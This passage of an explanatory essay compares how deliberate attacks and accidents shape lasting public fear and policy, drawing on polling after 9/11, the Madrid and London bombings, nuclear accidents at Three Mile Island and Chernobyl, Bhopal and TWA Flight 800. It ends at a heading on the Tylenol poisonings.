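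Intent may direct people towards punishment rather than precaution. An attack gives people someone to be angry with, and that anger can increase their support for arrests or military action while making them feel less in danger. They may then be less interested in safer products or stricter control of whatever was used in the attack. When nobody knows who carried out an attack, punishment is harder to pursue, so people may pay more attention to precautions.

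The study does not test this argument directly, because everybody in it was responding to the same attacks. Accidents caused by negligence can also make people angry, and that anger may lead them to demand precautions from the custodian. Tougher policy does not always mean punishment, since it can include stricter security for everybody.

### Terrorism and climate change

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has asked why Americans responded so strongly to terrorism and so weakly to climate change, which could also be catastrophic. In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007), he points out that the Iraq war cost the United States more than the expected cost of complying with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases.

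Part of Sunstein's explanation is that terrorism has an identifiable enemy. People can easily recall the September 11 attacks and picture Osama bin Laden, and they are outraged that he meant to kill them. Climate change results from the ordinary activities of billions of people who do not intend the harm. Sunstein has called the power of a known adversary to mobilise people the "Goldstein effect", after the hated enemy of the state in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

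Terrorism and climate change differ in so many other respects that comparing them cannot show how much of the contrast is due to the presence of an enemy. Sunstein himself gives costs and benefits an important role. In his view, Americans expected action against terrorism to protect them soon and at an acceptable cost, but expected action on climate change to cost a great deal and bring them little benefit in the near future. That difference could have produced much of the contrast even if neither problem had involved an enemy.

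American policy on the ozone layer supports this objection. The United States backed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although nobody had set out to destroy it. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Sunstein argues that the United States supported the treaty largely because the benefits to the country outweighed the costs. An enemy may make people readier to act, but the ozone case shows that a government can act strongly without one when the remedy is affordable and protects its own citizens.

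## How long fear and new institutions lasted after 9/11 and other attacks

Experiments measure how people react to an attack at the moment they read about it. To find out how long fear lasts, pollsters have to ask the same question for years after a real attack. Gallup has asked about personal worry over terrorism since 1995, so its polls can show how long fear lasted after the September 11 attacks.

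### Worry and priority since 2001

Most of the extra fear faded within weeks. The share of Americans who were very or somewhat worried peaked at 59% in early October 2001 and fell to 35% by late November (Gallup, 2026). It then fluctuated for two decades. It reached a low of 28% in January 2004, and was 36% in August 2011, 46% in September 2019 and 36% in August 2021. In August 2026, 25 years after the attacks, it was 37%, about the same as in late November 2001.

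The share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's most important problem took longer to fall but fell much further. Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010) traces the decline over the first decade, and GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026) gives the latest figure.

| | Very or somewhat worried | Named terrorism as the top problem |
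|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 24% (April 2000) | under 0.5% (September 2001) |
| October 2001 | 59% | 46% |
| September 2002 | 38% | 19% |
| After the London bombings, 2005 | 47% | 17% |
| June 2009 | 36% | 1% |
| December 2015 | 51% | 16% |
| August 2026 | 37% | under 1% |

Mentions of terrorism as the top problem fell partly because other problems grew, first the Iraq war and then the economy, which 58% of Americans named at the end of 2008. Many people could still worry about terrorism while ranking another problem above it. Before the Paris attacks in 2015, Gallup (2015) found that 49% were personally worried about terrorism in June and 3% named it as the top problem in early November.

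Much of the remaining worry is also mild. The share of Americans who were very worried about terrorism fell from 24% in early October 2001 to 11% in August 2026, when another 26% were somewhat worried. People who are only somewhat worried have little reason to rank terrorism above everyday concerns such as paying rent.

It is harder to say how far worry stayed above its old level, because the 24% figure from April 2000 comes from a single poll that asked only half its sample the question. The higher readings of the 1990s are no better as a baseline, because most came just after alarming news. The July 1996 poll, for example, came three days after TWA Flight 800 exploded, when many people suspected a bomb. Three of the four polls from 1995 to 1998 also asked about an attack "similar to the bombing in Oklahoma City", which could have raised the figures. The April 2000 poll is therefore the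 best available baseline, though a weak one. Worry was still 13 points higher in 2026, a gap too large for sampling error alone to explain, so it counts as lasting concern by the definition used here.

Public concern lasted unusually long after September 11, even compared with other deliberate attacks. In May 1999, a month after two teenagers killed 13 people at Columbine High School, 10% of Americans named guns as the country's top problem, but by January 2000 only 1% did. Gallup reports that the share reached 7% after the Newtown school shooting in 2012 and fell below 1% within a year.

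### Did the fear persist, or did later events renew it?

In a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart point out that worry dropped to about 40% by the end of 2001 and stayed near that level for 15 years. Some other measures never dropped. Soon after September 11, over 70% of Americans thought another attack with many deaths was likely, and about as many thought so in late 2013.

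Mueller and Stewart find this surprising because the danger was much smaller than people had expected. They estimate that after September 11, an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States was about one in 50 million, compared with one in 8,200 for a car crash. The second wave of attacks that intelligence officials expected never came, and American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011.

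One explanation for the lasting fear after 9/11 is that Americans saw Islamist terrorism as part of a hidden foreign conspiracy, much as they had once seen domestic communists. In 1954 some 40% of Americans thought communists at home were a great or very great danger, and about 30% still did in the mid-1970s, when the press had stopped writing about them. American radicals carried out hundreds of attacks in the 1970s without causing comparable anxiety, and worry after the Oklahoma City bombing faded within a few years. All these attackers meant to do harm, so on this account intent alone does not keep people afraid.

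Mueller and Stewart also argue that officials made policy in response to public fear more than they created that fear. In early 2015 President Barack Obama tried to reassure Americans that terrorism, and the Islamic State group in particular, did not threaten the country's existence. A year later, 77% of those who had followed news about the group believed that it did. Mueller and Stewart argue that leaders cannot create fear at will either, since many Americans have ignored warnings about genetically modified food and global warming.

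A competing explanation is that fear would have faded if later attacks, official warnings and politicians had not renewed it. Mueller and Stewart quote and reject an early version of this idea, the journalist H. L. Mencken's view that practical politics aimed to keep the public alarmed, but they accept that events caused temporary peaks. Worry rose from 38% in June 2005 to 47% after the London bombings in July, then fell to 41% by December. When bin Laden died, the share of Americans who expected an attack within weeks jumped to 62%, presumably because they feared revenge. Three months later it was 38%, according to Gallup's *Americans' Fear of Terrorism in U.S. Is Near Low Point* (2011).

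Official warnings had less consistent effects. In February 2003 the government raised its colour-coded terrorism alert to orange, the second-highest level. Gallup found 48% of respondents worried that weekend but only 36% ten days later, with the alert still in force. Worry was at 28%, its lowest level since the attacks, during another orange alert in January 2004, three weeks after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. A warning alone does not reliably frighten people, which supports Mueller and Stewart's argument.

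Political leadership may influence people's priorities more than their personal fear. After the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino in late 2015, the share of Republicans who named terrorism as the top problem rose from 4% to 24%, while the share of Democrats rose from 3% to 9% (Riffkin, 2015, *Americans Name Terrorism as No. 1 U.S. Problem*). Both groups knew of the same attacks, so the difference must come from something else, such as what their leaders said or what they already believed. In August 2026, by contrast, 40% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats were worried about becoming victims, a difference well within the margin of error.

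Polls taken in quiet periods are a better test, because fear that has reached a plateau should hold through them, while fear renewed by events should fade. Several of Gallup's recent readings on personal worry are a poor guide because they came just after an attack or just before an anniversary. Gallup also asks each March how much people worry about a future terrorist attack in the United States. The share answering "a great deal" fell from 49% in 2002 to 34% in 2013, climbed to 51% in 2015 after the rise of the Islamic State, and fell to 31% in 2020. That pattern looks more like fading and renewal than a plateau, although nobody asked a comparable question before September 11.

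More recent data conflict on whether concern about terrorism has risen or fallen. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share of Americans who call terrorism a major threat to the country fell by nine points between March 2020 and 2025. Over the same years, the share who worried a great deal about another attack rose from 31% to 40%; the 2025 figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *Twenty-five years later, polls show what Sept. 11 changed*.

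Changes in what Americans fear provide another test of Mueller and Stewart's explanation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2026, 33% of Americans named domestic terrorism as the biggest threat to the safety of ordinary people and 20% named foreign terrorism, according to The Standard's *25 years after 911 Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign attacks* (2026). In 2013 the figures were 21% and 28%. If a foreign conspiracy had sustained the fear, personal worry should have fallen as Americans came to see foreign terrorism as the lesser threat, but it fell only from 40% in 2013 to 37% in 2026.

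Gallup's *Majority in U.S. Still Say 9/11 Permanently Altered How People Live* (2026) reports that 28% of adults under 30 were worried in 2026, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and older. This gap is weak evidence that memory of the attacks keeps older people afraid, because young adults were already less worried in 2011, when nearly all of them could remember September 11.

In an experiment reported in *Putting Terror in Its Place*, Silverman, Kent and Gelpi (2022) gave Americans facts about how the risk of terrorism compares with other risks. Fear fell to roughly its level before September 11 and was still at that level two weeks later. This result also contradicts the claim that nothing will calm people who want to be afraid. Reassuring people is harder in everyday life, where they hear news of further attacks as well as the statistics.

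The polls are consistent with a modest level of background worry and repeated, short-lived increases. They are not enough to determine whether public worry drove policy. To test that, researchers would need frequent polls on a fixed schedule and dated records of attacks, warnings and speeches. If Mueller and Stewart are right, worry should usually rise before politicians begin to talk more about terrorism, whereas if leaders create the fear, their speeches should come first, including in months without an attack.

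When an airliner crashed in New York on 12 November 2001, killing 265 people, many at first mistook the accident for a terrorist attack. Mueller and Stewart suggest that the crash, like the anthrax letters, may have reinforced the alarm. Worry was at 39% in early November and 35% two weeks after the crash, so any increase must have been brief.

### Travel after Madrid and London

In March 2004 bombs on four trains in Madrid killed 191 people. In July 2005 bombs on three Underground trains and a bus in London killed 52. Riffkin reports that the share of Americans who named terrorism as their country's top problem reached 19% after Madrid and 17% after London, and soon fell both times. These answers show how much the alarm spread to the United States, but changes in local travel are a better measure of how Spaniards and Londoners reacted.

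Spaniards took fewer trains for two months after the Madrid bombings, according to a study by Alejandro López-Rousseau that Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) review in *Terrorism, Dread Risk and Bicycle Accidents*. They did not switch to cars, and both road traffic and road deaths decreased.

Ayton and colleagues used figures from other years to estimate how much people would have travelled in London without the bombings, allowing for the season and long-term trends. They then compared these estimates with how much people did travel.

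| London, after the bombings | Predicted | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground journeys, late July 2005 to March 2006 | 788.8 million | 733.2 million | −7.1% |
| Cyclists counted on main roads, same period | 932,168 | 1,030,806 | +10.6% |
| Cyclist casualties, July to December 2005 | 1,390 | 1,604 | +15.4% |
| Car casualties, July to December 2005 | 7,674 | 7,502 | −2.2% |

Over six months, 214 more cyclists were injured or killed than expected, most of them injured. Ayton and colleagues suggest that some Londoners avoided the Underground out of fear and took up cycling, which is more dangerous. Few could drive instead, because parking was scarce and the city charged £8 a day to drive into the centre.

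The bombings may not account for all 214 extra cyclist casualties. Casualties had already been 35 above the prediction in the first half of the year. London had also raised its driving charge from £5 to £8 three days before the attacks, which could have led some drivers to cycle but would not explain the fall in Underground travel. The study did not follow individual travellers, so it cannot show that the people who stopped using the Underground were the ones who started cycling.

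Researchers have disputed a similar claim about the United States for years. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that 1,595 more people died on American roads in the year after September 11 because travellers drove instead of flying. Su and colleagues objected that driving grew by about 2.9% in a typical year. They found an increase in road deaths only in the Northeast, near the attacks, and attributed the increase to stress. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer later found that deaths rose in states where people drove more, regardless of location. Driving increased most in states with more highways and cars per person.

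How people travel after an attack seems to depend on the alternatives available as well as on fear. López-Rousseau thought Spaniards might have reacted less because they had lived through decades of bombings, but Britain had too, and Londoners still changed how they travelled. New airport checks after 9/11 also made flying slower, so not everybody who stopped flying was afraid. Safety measures can also put people off travelling after an accident. Following the Hatfield rail crash in 2000, the British regulator imposed speed limits that caused long delays, and some observers claimed that passengers who switched to the roads died as a result.

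The change in Madrid lasted two months. In London, Underground travel was still below the predicted level when the data ended in March 2006, less than nine months after the bombings. Neither study therefore shows an effect long enough to meet the one-year test for lasting concern.

### The institutions that outlasted the fear

Congress and the federal government created a series of safeguards within two years of September 11. All of them still exist in some form.

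| Safeguard | Start | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act, which widened surveillance and police powers | October 2001 | Mostly permanent; powers over business records and roving wiretaps expired in March 2020 |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers | November 2001 | About 60,000 employees at more than 440 airports |
| Department of Homeland Security, a merger of 22 agencies | Law passed in November 2002; opened in March 2003 | White House request of $63 billion for fiscal 2027 |
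| Reinforced cockpit doors | Airlines had to fit them by April 2003 | Still compulsory; a 2023 rule added a second barrier on new airliners |

The staffing figure comes from WTOP News' *Trump’s pick to lead TSA calls private airport screening program ‘pro-worker’* (2026), and the budget request from NTD's *White House Budget Calls for Increased Privatization of Airport Security Screening*.

Private companies screened all American air passengers until the attacks, and in 2004 the government allowed a few airports to use contractors again, according to AirlineGeeks' *White House Budget Would Push Privatization of TSA* (2026). In 2026 the Trump administration proposed a budget that would have spent $477.3 million on private screening at about 250 smaller airports and cut more than 4,500 TSA posts to save $529.3 million, according to AP's *House committee discusses modernizing the TSA* (2026).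 The net saving would have been about $52 million.

At a congressional hearing, the head of the main airline trade group, the chief executive of Dallas Fort Worth airport and the president of the screeners' union opposed making private screening compulsory. Under a separate plan, called Gold+, contractors would have bought and run the screening equipment as well. Afar's *TSA’s Plan to Privatize Security Was Quietly Canceled* reports that the TSA dropped Gold+ on 24 August, three months after announcing it. Both plans would have kept airport screening but changed who employed the screeners.

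A large workforce helps protect an agency. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), which represents the screeners, sued for records about Gold+. AFGE's *TSA’s 25th Anniversary is Time to Renew Commitment to Federal Workers* (2026) presents the TSA's creation as a decision by Congress to trust federal employees with the nation's safety. The agency also has its own income from a passenger security fee. But none of this ensures that staff are treated well. Homeland Security went without funding from mid-February 2026, as The Spokesman-Review's *TSA looks to privatize amid continued funding lapse woes* describes, and about 1,100 TSA officers resigned after working for weeks without pay.

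Politicians also have reason to fear being blamed for removing a safeguard. Voters can easily connect a later attack to that decision, but few people will thank politicians for shorter queues or lower spending if no attack follows. Opponents of privatising airport screening appealed to this fear. According to PBS's *What to know about TSA Gold+*, the union's president called privatisation a "step backwards" and recalled the "deadly consequences" of the old system. Senator Andy Kim opened his case against it by invoking the approaching anniversary of September 11, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Andy Kim Warns Against Trump Aim to Privatize Airport Security Screening*.

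Mueller and Stewart think officials exaggerate the danger of being blamed for a terrorist attack, since few if any have lost their posts because of one. But officials' expectation of blame can influence their decisions even when that expectation is wrong. Obama often told his staff that terrorism killed fewer Americans than falls in bathtubs, but his advisers worked to stop him from saying so in public because they feared he would seem insensitive.

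Temporary laws are easier to end than permanent agencies because opponents only have to prevent their renewal, whereas abolishing the TSA would require getting a bill through Congress. The Patriot Act's powers over business records and roving wiretaps expired this way in 2020. A 2008 law that allowed warrantless monitoring of some of Americans' communications also lapsed in June 2026, although the administration has asked Congress to restore it. Public opinion may have made that lapse easier, as 65% of Americans opposed such monitoring in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

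Airport security, by contrast, is popular. In the same poll, 71% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans thought the stricter checks were worth the disruption, and only 23% of Americans wanted private contractors to take over. People can support a safeguard without being very frightened, and some may feel safe because of it. Self-interested staff and nervous politicians therefore don't fully explain why the checks have lasted.

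A safeguard that has lasted is not necessarily worth its cost. Stewart and Mueller estimated in 2008 that the extra spending on homeland security cost between $64 million and $600 million for each life saved, while American regulators usually accept $1 million to $10 million. Such estimates depend on how many attacks the spending prevents, which nobody can observe directly.

### Fear of attackers rather than aircraft

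The hijackers used airliners as weapons, yet aviation did not become a lasting public concern. According to Mueller and Stewart, air travel took more than three years to recover fully. Many people kept flying despite their doubts. The share of respondents who told Gallup they were less willing to fly was 33% a year after the attacks, 24% in 2011 and 32% in 2017.

The share of Americans who were less willing to attend events with thousands of people rose from 30% in September 2001 to 38% in June 2017, by which time it had overtaken the share who were less willing to fly. By then gunmen had attacked a concert hall in Paris and a nightclub in Orlando, and a suicide bomber had struck a concert in Manchester a few weeks before the poll. People seem to have become more cautious about the kinds of places that had been attacked more recently. The 9/11 attacks did not leave a lasting stigma on New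 York and Washington, where property prices continued to rise until the recession.

Government spending went largely towards fighting the attackers. The United States spent $5.93 trillion on countering terrorism between September 11 and the end of fiscal 2019, including the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to an estimate cited by Silverman and colleagues. At home, Congress took airport screening away from the private companies that had failed to stop the hijackers, and airlines had to strengthen their cockpit doors. Later rules, such as the 2006 limits on liquids, restricted what passengers could carry. These measures tightened aviation security, but they were meant to keep attackers away from aircraft so that everyone else could keep flying.

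## Accidents that changed opinion and law

After September 11, Americans feared terrorists but kept flying. The accidents at the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl nuclear power stations, in 1979 and 1986, by contrast made people concerned about reactors and the organisations that ran them. Nuclear power is therefore strong evidence against the view that attacks cause more lasting concern than accidents, although researchers disagree about how much of its decline the accidents caused.

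### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down because of mechanical failure and human error, according to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*. The radiation leak was minor and killed nobody, but support for new reactors fell at once. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls, gives the results of a question the polling company Harris asked repeatedly.

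| | Lead of those who favoured building more plants over those opposed |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

Support dipped in the autumn when the Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, published its report, although no second accident had happened. This fits the assumption in Burns and Slovic's simulation that an investigation keeps a risk in the public mind.

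Views on the safety of nuclear plants changed much less than views on building new ones. The share who called plants "not so safe" was only two points higher a week after the accident than in October 1978. Perhaps many people already had doubts, and the accident made those doubts matter more to their views on new plants. In three early national polls, between 50% and 75% rejected the idea that the accident was a freak occurrence, and in the Washington area 52% thought a much worse accident was at least somewhat likely. By these measures the accident had a high signal value, even though it had done little physical harm.

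A majority of the public consistently accused Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, of concealing the danger, while opinion of the federal regulator was almost evenly divided. *Nuclear reactions*, an article in a policy journal, reports that trust in the nuclear industry fell to an all-time low.

Most people wanted stricter conditions on nuclear power, not an end to it. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until the safety questions were answered, but only 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant permanently. These figures depend heavily on wording. Resources for the Future found that changing how much reassurance about safety a question contained could move opposition by 40 points.

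Gallup found that 45% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area in June 1976 and 60% did in April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident. Most of that increase probably came before the accident, because Harris had already found 56% opposed to a local plant in October 1978, and a poll shortly after the accident showed virtually no further change.

Gallup also found that the share of Americans who wanted to cut back nuclear operations until stricter regulations were in place rose from 40% in 1976 to 66% just after the accident, and was still 55% in 1980. Because opposition was already rising between the 1976 poll and the accident, these figures can't show how much of the lasting increase the accident caused.

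Changes in regulation are easier to trace to the Three Mile Island accident. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made operators improve training, control rooms and emergency plans. The industry set up its own body to inspect plants later that year. The plant's undamaged reactor did not restart until 1985, as Physics Today notes. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, the accident led to more regulations and stronger enforcement, which a Republican Congress attacked in the 1990s.

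### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 was far worse. Operators' negligence and critical design flaws caused it. The burning reactor released radioactive material for about nine days, and some of it fell as far away as Wales and Scandinavia. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites a Finnish survey in which positive opinions of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22% immediately after the accident and negative opinions rose from 32% to 44%.

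Chernobyl's effect on opinion in the United States is disputed. Gallup found 73% opposed to a local plant in June 1986, up 13 points from its previous figure in 1979, but some of that rise may have come before the accident. The sociologist Eugene Rosa analysed a longer series of polls, but accounts of his findings conflict. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, he writes that Three Mile Island left the public ambivalent and that Chernobyl then "crystallized opposition". IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports him as finding that opposition had grown strongly in the early 1980s, largely in step with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* agrees with the second account, describing a slight dip in support that had reversed by the autumn. Its account needs some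 caution because the consultancy works on public opinion about nuclear energy.

Sweden offers a better test because the fallout landed unevenly. Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, matched contamination in each municipality with votes for the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. After adjusting for views on nuclear power before the accident, he found that voters in areas with more fallout were more likely to support the Greens. The accident therefore still affected voting two years later. Surveys suggest that opposition to nuclear energy also grew in those areas, mainly among people who followed local media closely. Because the study compares areas within Sweden, it could miss any change in opinion across the whole country.

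People who live near a nuclear plant may react less to a nuclear accident than people who live farther away. Rogers (1997), in *The Dynamics of Risk Perception*, cites survey data on people at different distances from nuclear plants that showed little change in response to Chernobyl. He suggests that neighbours judge a plant by years of uneventful operation, so one more piece of news has little effect on their views. People farther away mostly hear about a plant when something has gone wrong. On this theory, a long public dispute should change perceptions more than a single accident, because people hear about the danger repeatedly. For his own study, Rogers interviewed residents of two Texan towns before and after a chemical-plant fire in one and a dispute over a planned waste incinerator in the other. He concluded that the social processes that keep public attention on a risk are at least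 as important as its physical and psychological features.

Some American concern about reactors persisted for more than a decade. In a 1999 Associated Press poll, half of respondents thought a serious accident at an American nuclear plant was likely, the same share as in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*. Support for using nuclear energy was 45%, down ten points over the decade. Later polls found higher support. Gallup found the country split 49% to 49% in March 2019, and Bisconti Research (2026) reports 77% in favour.

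Both the price of other fuels and memories of accidents affect support for nuclear power. Gallup recorded a fall in support from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016. Makarin and colleagues attribute this to the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, but Gallup thought cheap oil and gas were the more likely reason for Americans' hesitance.

### Did the accidents stop nuclear construction?

Makarin and colleagues compared 34 countries that had built nuclear plants. In 1985 these countries had 363 working reactors, 294 of them in democracies. Before Chernobyl the average democracy added about one reactor a year. Immediately afterwards the rate fell to less than one every two years, and it later approached zero.

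A regression compared each country's yearly growth in reactors before and after the accident. In the simplest version, growth fell by 0.7 reactors a year in democracies and did not change elsewhere. When the regression also accounted for national income or each country's existing trend, the estimated fall was 1.0 to 1.2 in democracies and about 0.3 in other countries.

A reactor starts operating many years after a company orders it. The last American order dates from 1978, and utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, according to Koomey in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. The plants that opened in the early 1980s were left over from an earlier boom. The number of working reactors in the United States stopped growing in the mid-1980s, but it would have done so at about the same time without the Chernobyl accident. The timing therefore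 does not show that Chernobyl mattered and Three Mile Island did not.

This objection also weakens the claim by Poberejsky and Gex (2024) that Three Mile Island halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. Koomey, writing with Nate Hultman, calculates that about 40% of all cancelled American reactors had been cancelled before 1979. Several other problems were already hurting the industry:

- Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis to about 3% from the late 1970s.
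- Utilities had far more generating capacity than they needed. They usually aimed for a reserve of 15% to 20% above peak demand, but had between 27% and 41% from 1974 to 1984.
- Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which made it very expensive to borrow for a project that took a decade to build.
- Companies had started building some reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete.

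Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had not had a comparable accident. Koomey concludes that these other factors together did more than Three Mile Island to prevent new orders. Hultman and Koomey (2013) make the same argument but accept that safety concerns made the public more averse to new plants.

There is good evidence that the decline started before 1979, but it doesn't settle whether the industry would have recovered without the accidents. About 60% of the cancellations came in or after 1979, and new safety rules, which raised costs and delayed plants already under construction, may have caused some of them. Koomey lists the industry's loss of credibility as one of its main problems, and Three Mile Island contributed to that loss. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) treats Chernobyl as one factor among several.

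An accident can also help people who opposed a technology for other reasons. Makarin and colleagues found that donations from fossil fuel companies to members of Congress were associated with more votes against nuclear power only after Chernobyl, especially when the vote was close. They compared votes by the same member over time, so fixed differences between members cannot explain the result, but members who turned against nuclear power after the accident might have attracted more donations for that reason. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy after the accident, but no more likely to speak about other public safety issues. Coal interests had opposed nuclear power for decades, and Chernobyl seems to have made their case more persuasive.

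Some governments changed policy soon after Chernobyl. Italians voted in November 1987 to repeal laws that helped the state site new nuclear plants, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Engineers modified other reactors of the Chernobyl type, and countries agreed to notify one another of accidents that could affect them.

### Bhopal and the right to know

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, over the surrounding city. The gas killed several thousand people. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the business that ran the plant.

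The Bhopal disaster led to a law in the United States. Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, made the same chemical that had leaked at Bhopal, and in August 1985 a different chemical leaked from the plant and sent more than a hundred people to hospital. In October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which required companies to tell local officials which hazardous chemicals they stored and to report dangerous leaks immediately. Communities had to prepare emergency plans. The act also created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record, still kept today, of the toxic chemicals that factories release each year.

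As with nuclear power, the movement for change began before the accident. Unions and environmental groups had campaigned for a right to know since the 1970s, and several states and cities had passed their own laws. Bhopal brought the campaigners national attention, and the leak at Institute made it harder to argue that such accidents happened only in poor countries.

Union Carbide maintained that a disgruntled employee had sabotaged the plant by letting water into a storage tank, which set off the reaction. The Indian authorities rejected this account, and in 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former managers of causing death by negligence. Even if the company had been right, the saboteur would have been an employee, not an outside enemy. Several safety systems that should have contained the gas were also out of service, so sabotage did not explain why so many people died. Congress did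 not need to settle the dispute, because Americans who lived near chemical plants could be in danger however the water had entered the tank.

### When there is no attacker to blame

The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Bhopal happened at industrial plants. No outside group had misused the technology, so managers, designers and regulators had to answer for what went wrong. Other plants could also be dangerous, since badly trained operators might work at any reactor, a design flaw affects every plant of the same type, and other towns had chemical works too.

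This signal should be stronger for plants that more closely resemble the one that failed. American reactors differed greatly from the one at Chernobyl, which the industry could point out. That might explain why the accident affected American opinion less than its severity would suggest, though no poll cited here tests this.

After an accident, people can direct their concern only at the thing that caused the harm and those in charge of it. This applies to accidental explosions of ammonium nitrate, laboratory leaks, and security company CrowdStrike's faulty update, which crashed computers around the world in 2024. After an attack, a company can present itself as another victim, and a government can promise to catch the culprit without requiring changes to the product.

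The Doña Paz sinking showed that having nobody else to blame does not guarantee reform. Three Mile Island and Bhopal affected the United States, a rich country with established regulators and campaigners who already knew what changes they wanted.

### TWA Flight 800

The American government responded to a 1996 plane crash first as a possible attack and then as an accident, which allows a closer comparison. On 17 July TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island shortly after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. Many people immediately suspected a bomb or a missile. The FBI found no evidence of a crime and closed its investigation in November 1997. In August 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit.

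| Response | Date | Time after the crash | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Clinton creates a commission on aviation safety and security | August 1996 | 5 weeks | Attackers |
| The commission recommends more explosive detection and checks on passengers and bags | September 1996 | 8 weeks | Attackers |
| Congress passes a law that takes up many of these proposals | October 1996 | 12 weeks | Attackers |
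| The NTSB calls for less flammable fuel tanks | December 1996 | 5 months | Aircraft |
| The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) orders a review of what could ignite fuel in tanks | 2001 | 5 years | Aircraft |
| The FAA requires airliners to have less flammable tanks | July 2008 | 12 years | Aircraft |

The government proposed measures against bombings within eight weeks of the crash, although a bomb had not caused it, but took twelve years to require a remedy for the actual hazard. It is fairer to count from August 2000, when investigators announced the cause, but that still leaves eight years. Uncertainty about the cause cannot explain all of the delay, because the NTSB had recommended safer fuel tanks within five months of the crash.

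Belief in an attack put aviation security on the agenda in 1996, and new measures began quickly, but attention faded before they were finished. Two months after September 11, Congress passed another law, which finally gave the government until the end of 2002 to start checking every bag in the hold for explosives. Government Executive's *It Takes a Tragedy* (2003) describes the history of American aviation security as "complacency punctuated by terrorist bombings".

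The contrast in speed may also have little to do with intent. The bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988 had already led to years of debate about explosives in luggage, and detection machines were on sale by 1996. Industry advisers had judged the existing methods of making fuel tanks less flammable too expensive, and engineers had no cheap method until the early 2000s. The expected benefit of safer tanks was also small because flying was already very safe. According to Brookings (2016), fewer than 14,000 people died in American airline disasters before 2000, roughly a third of the number who die on the roads in a single year.

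Terrorism was also unusually prominent that summer. A truck bomb had killed 19 American servicemen in Saudi Arabia three weeks before the crash, and another bomb exploded at the Atlanta Olympics ten days after it. The federal government might have reacted more slowly to a suspected bombing in a year with less terrorism.

Regulators moved faster after another accident in 1996. In May, a cargo hold fire brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida and killed 110 people. Less than two years later, the FAA required fire detection and suppression in such holds, a measure it had earlier rejected as too costly. The technology already existed, whereas there was no affordable system for fuel tanks. The slow response to Flight 800 is therefore weak evidence that governments respond faster to attacks than to accidents.

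The 1996 explosion of TWA Flight 800 suggests that the suspected cause of a disaster influences what new safety measures target. While people suspected a bomb, the new measures dealt mainly with passengers and luggage, and the aircraft's design received far less political attention. If investigators had never recovered enough wreckage to rule out a bomb, the dangerous fuel tanks might have stayed in use even longer.

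### Birkland's comparisons

Birkland's studies of focusing events cover many more cases, but they do not isolate the effect of intent. None of the disasters in *After Disaster* involved an attacker, yet their political results varied widely. Earthquakes did more than hurricanes to advance federal policy on reducing future damage, largely because scientists and engineers had organised to press for it, while hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates.

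The visibility of the damage also mattered. Television could show oil-covered birds after the Exxon Valdez spill, and the industry could hardly deny the harm. At Three Mile Island, any harm to people was invisible, so opponents of nuclear power could call the accident a near-catastrophe while the industry argued that its safety systems had worked. Resources for the Future cites this ambiguity as one reason the accident did not turn more Americans against nuclear power.

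Birkland later studied aviation security, where he could consider attacks as well as accidents. He found that September 11 created an opportunity to pass new laws, but that most of the ideas in them were older, with some innovation in cockpit security. Officials already knew the options from the debates after the bombing of Pan Am 103 and the crash of Flight 800, an accident that people had mistaken for a bombing, so Congress could act quickly in 2001.

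## When an attack leads to controls on what the attacker used

After September 11 the United States spent far more on pursuing terrorists than on changing aircraft. The response to the Tylenol poisonings of 1982 focused instead on the product. Nobody caught the poisoner, but within weeks the federal government had ordered new packaging for most medicines sold without a prescription.

### The Tylenol poisonings

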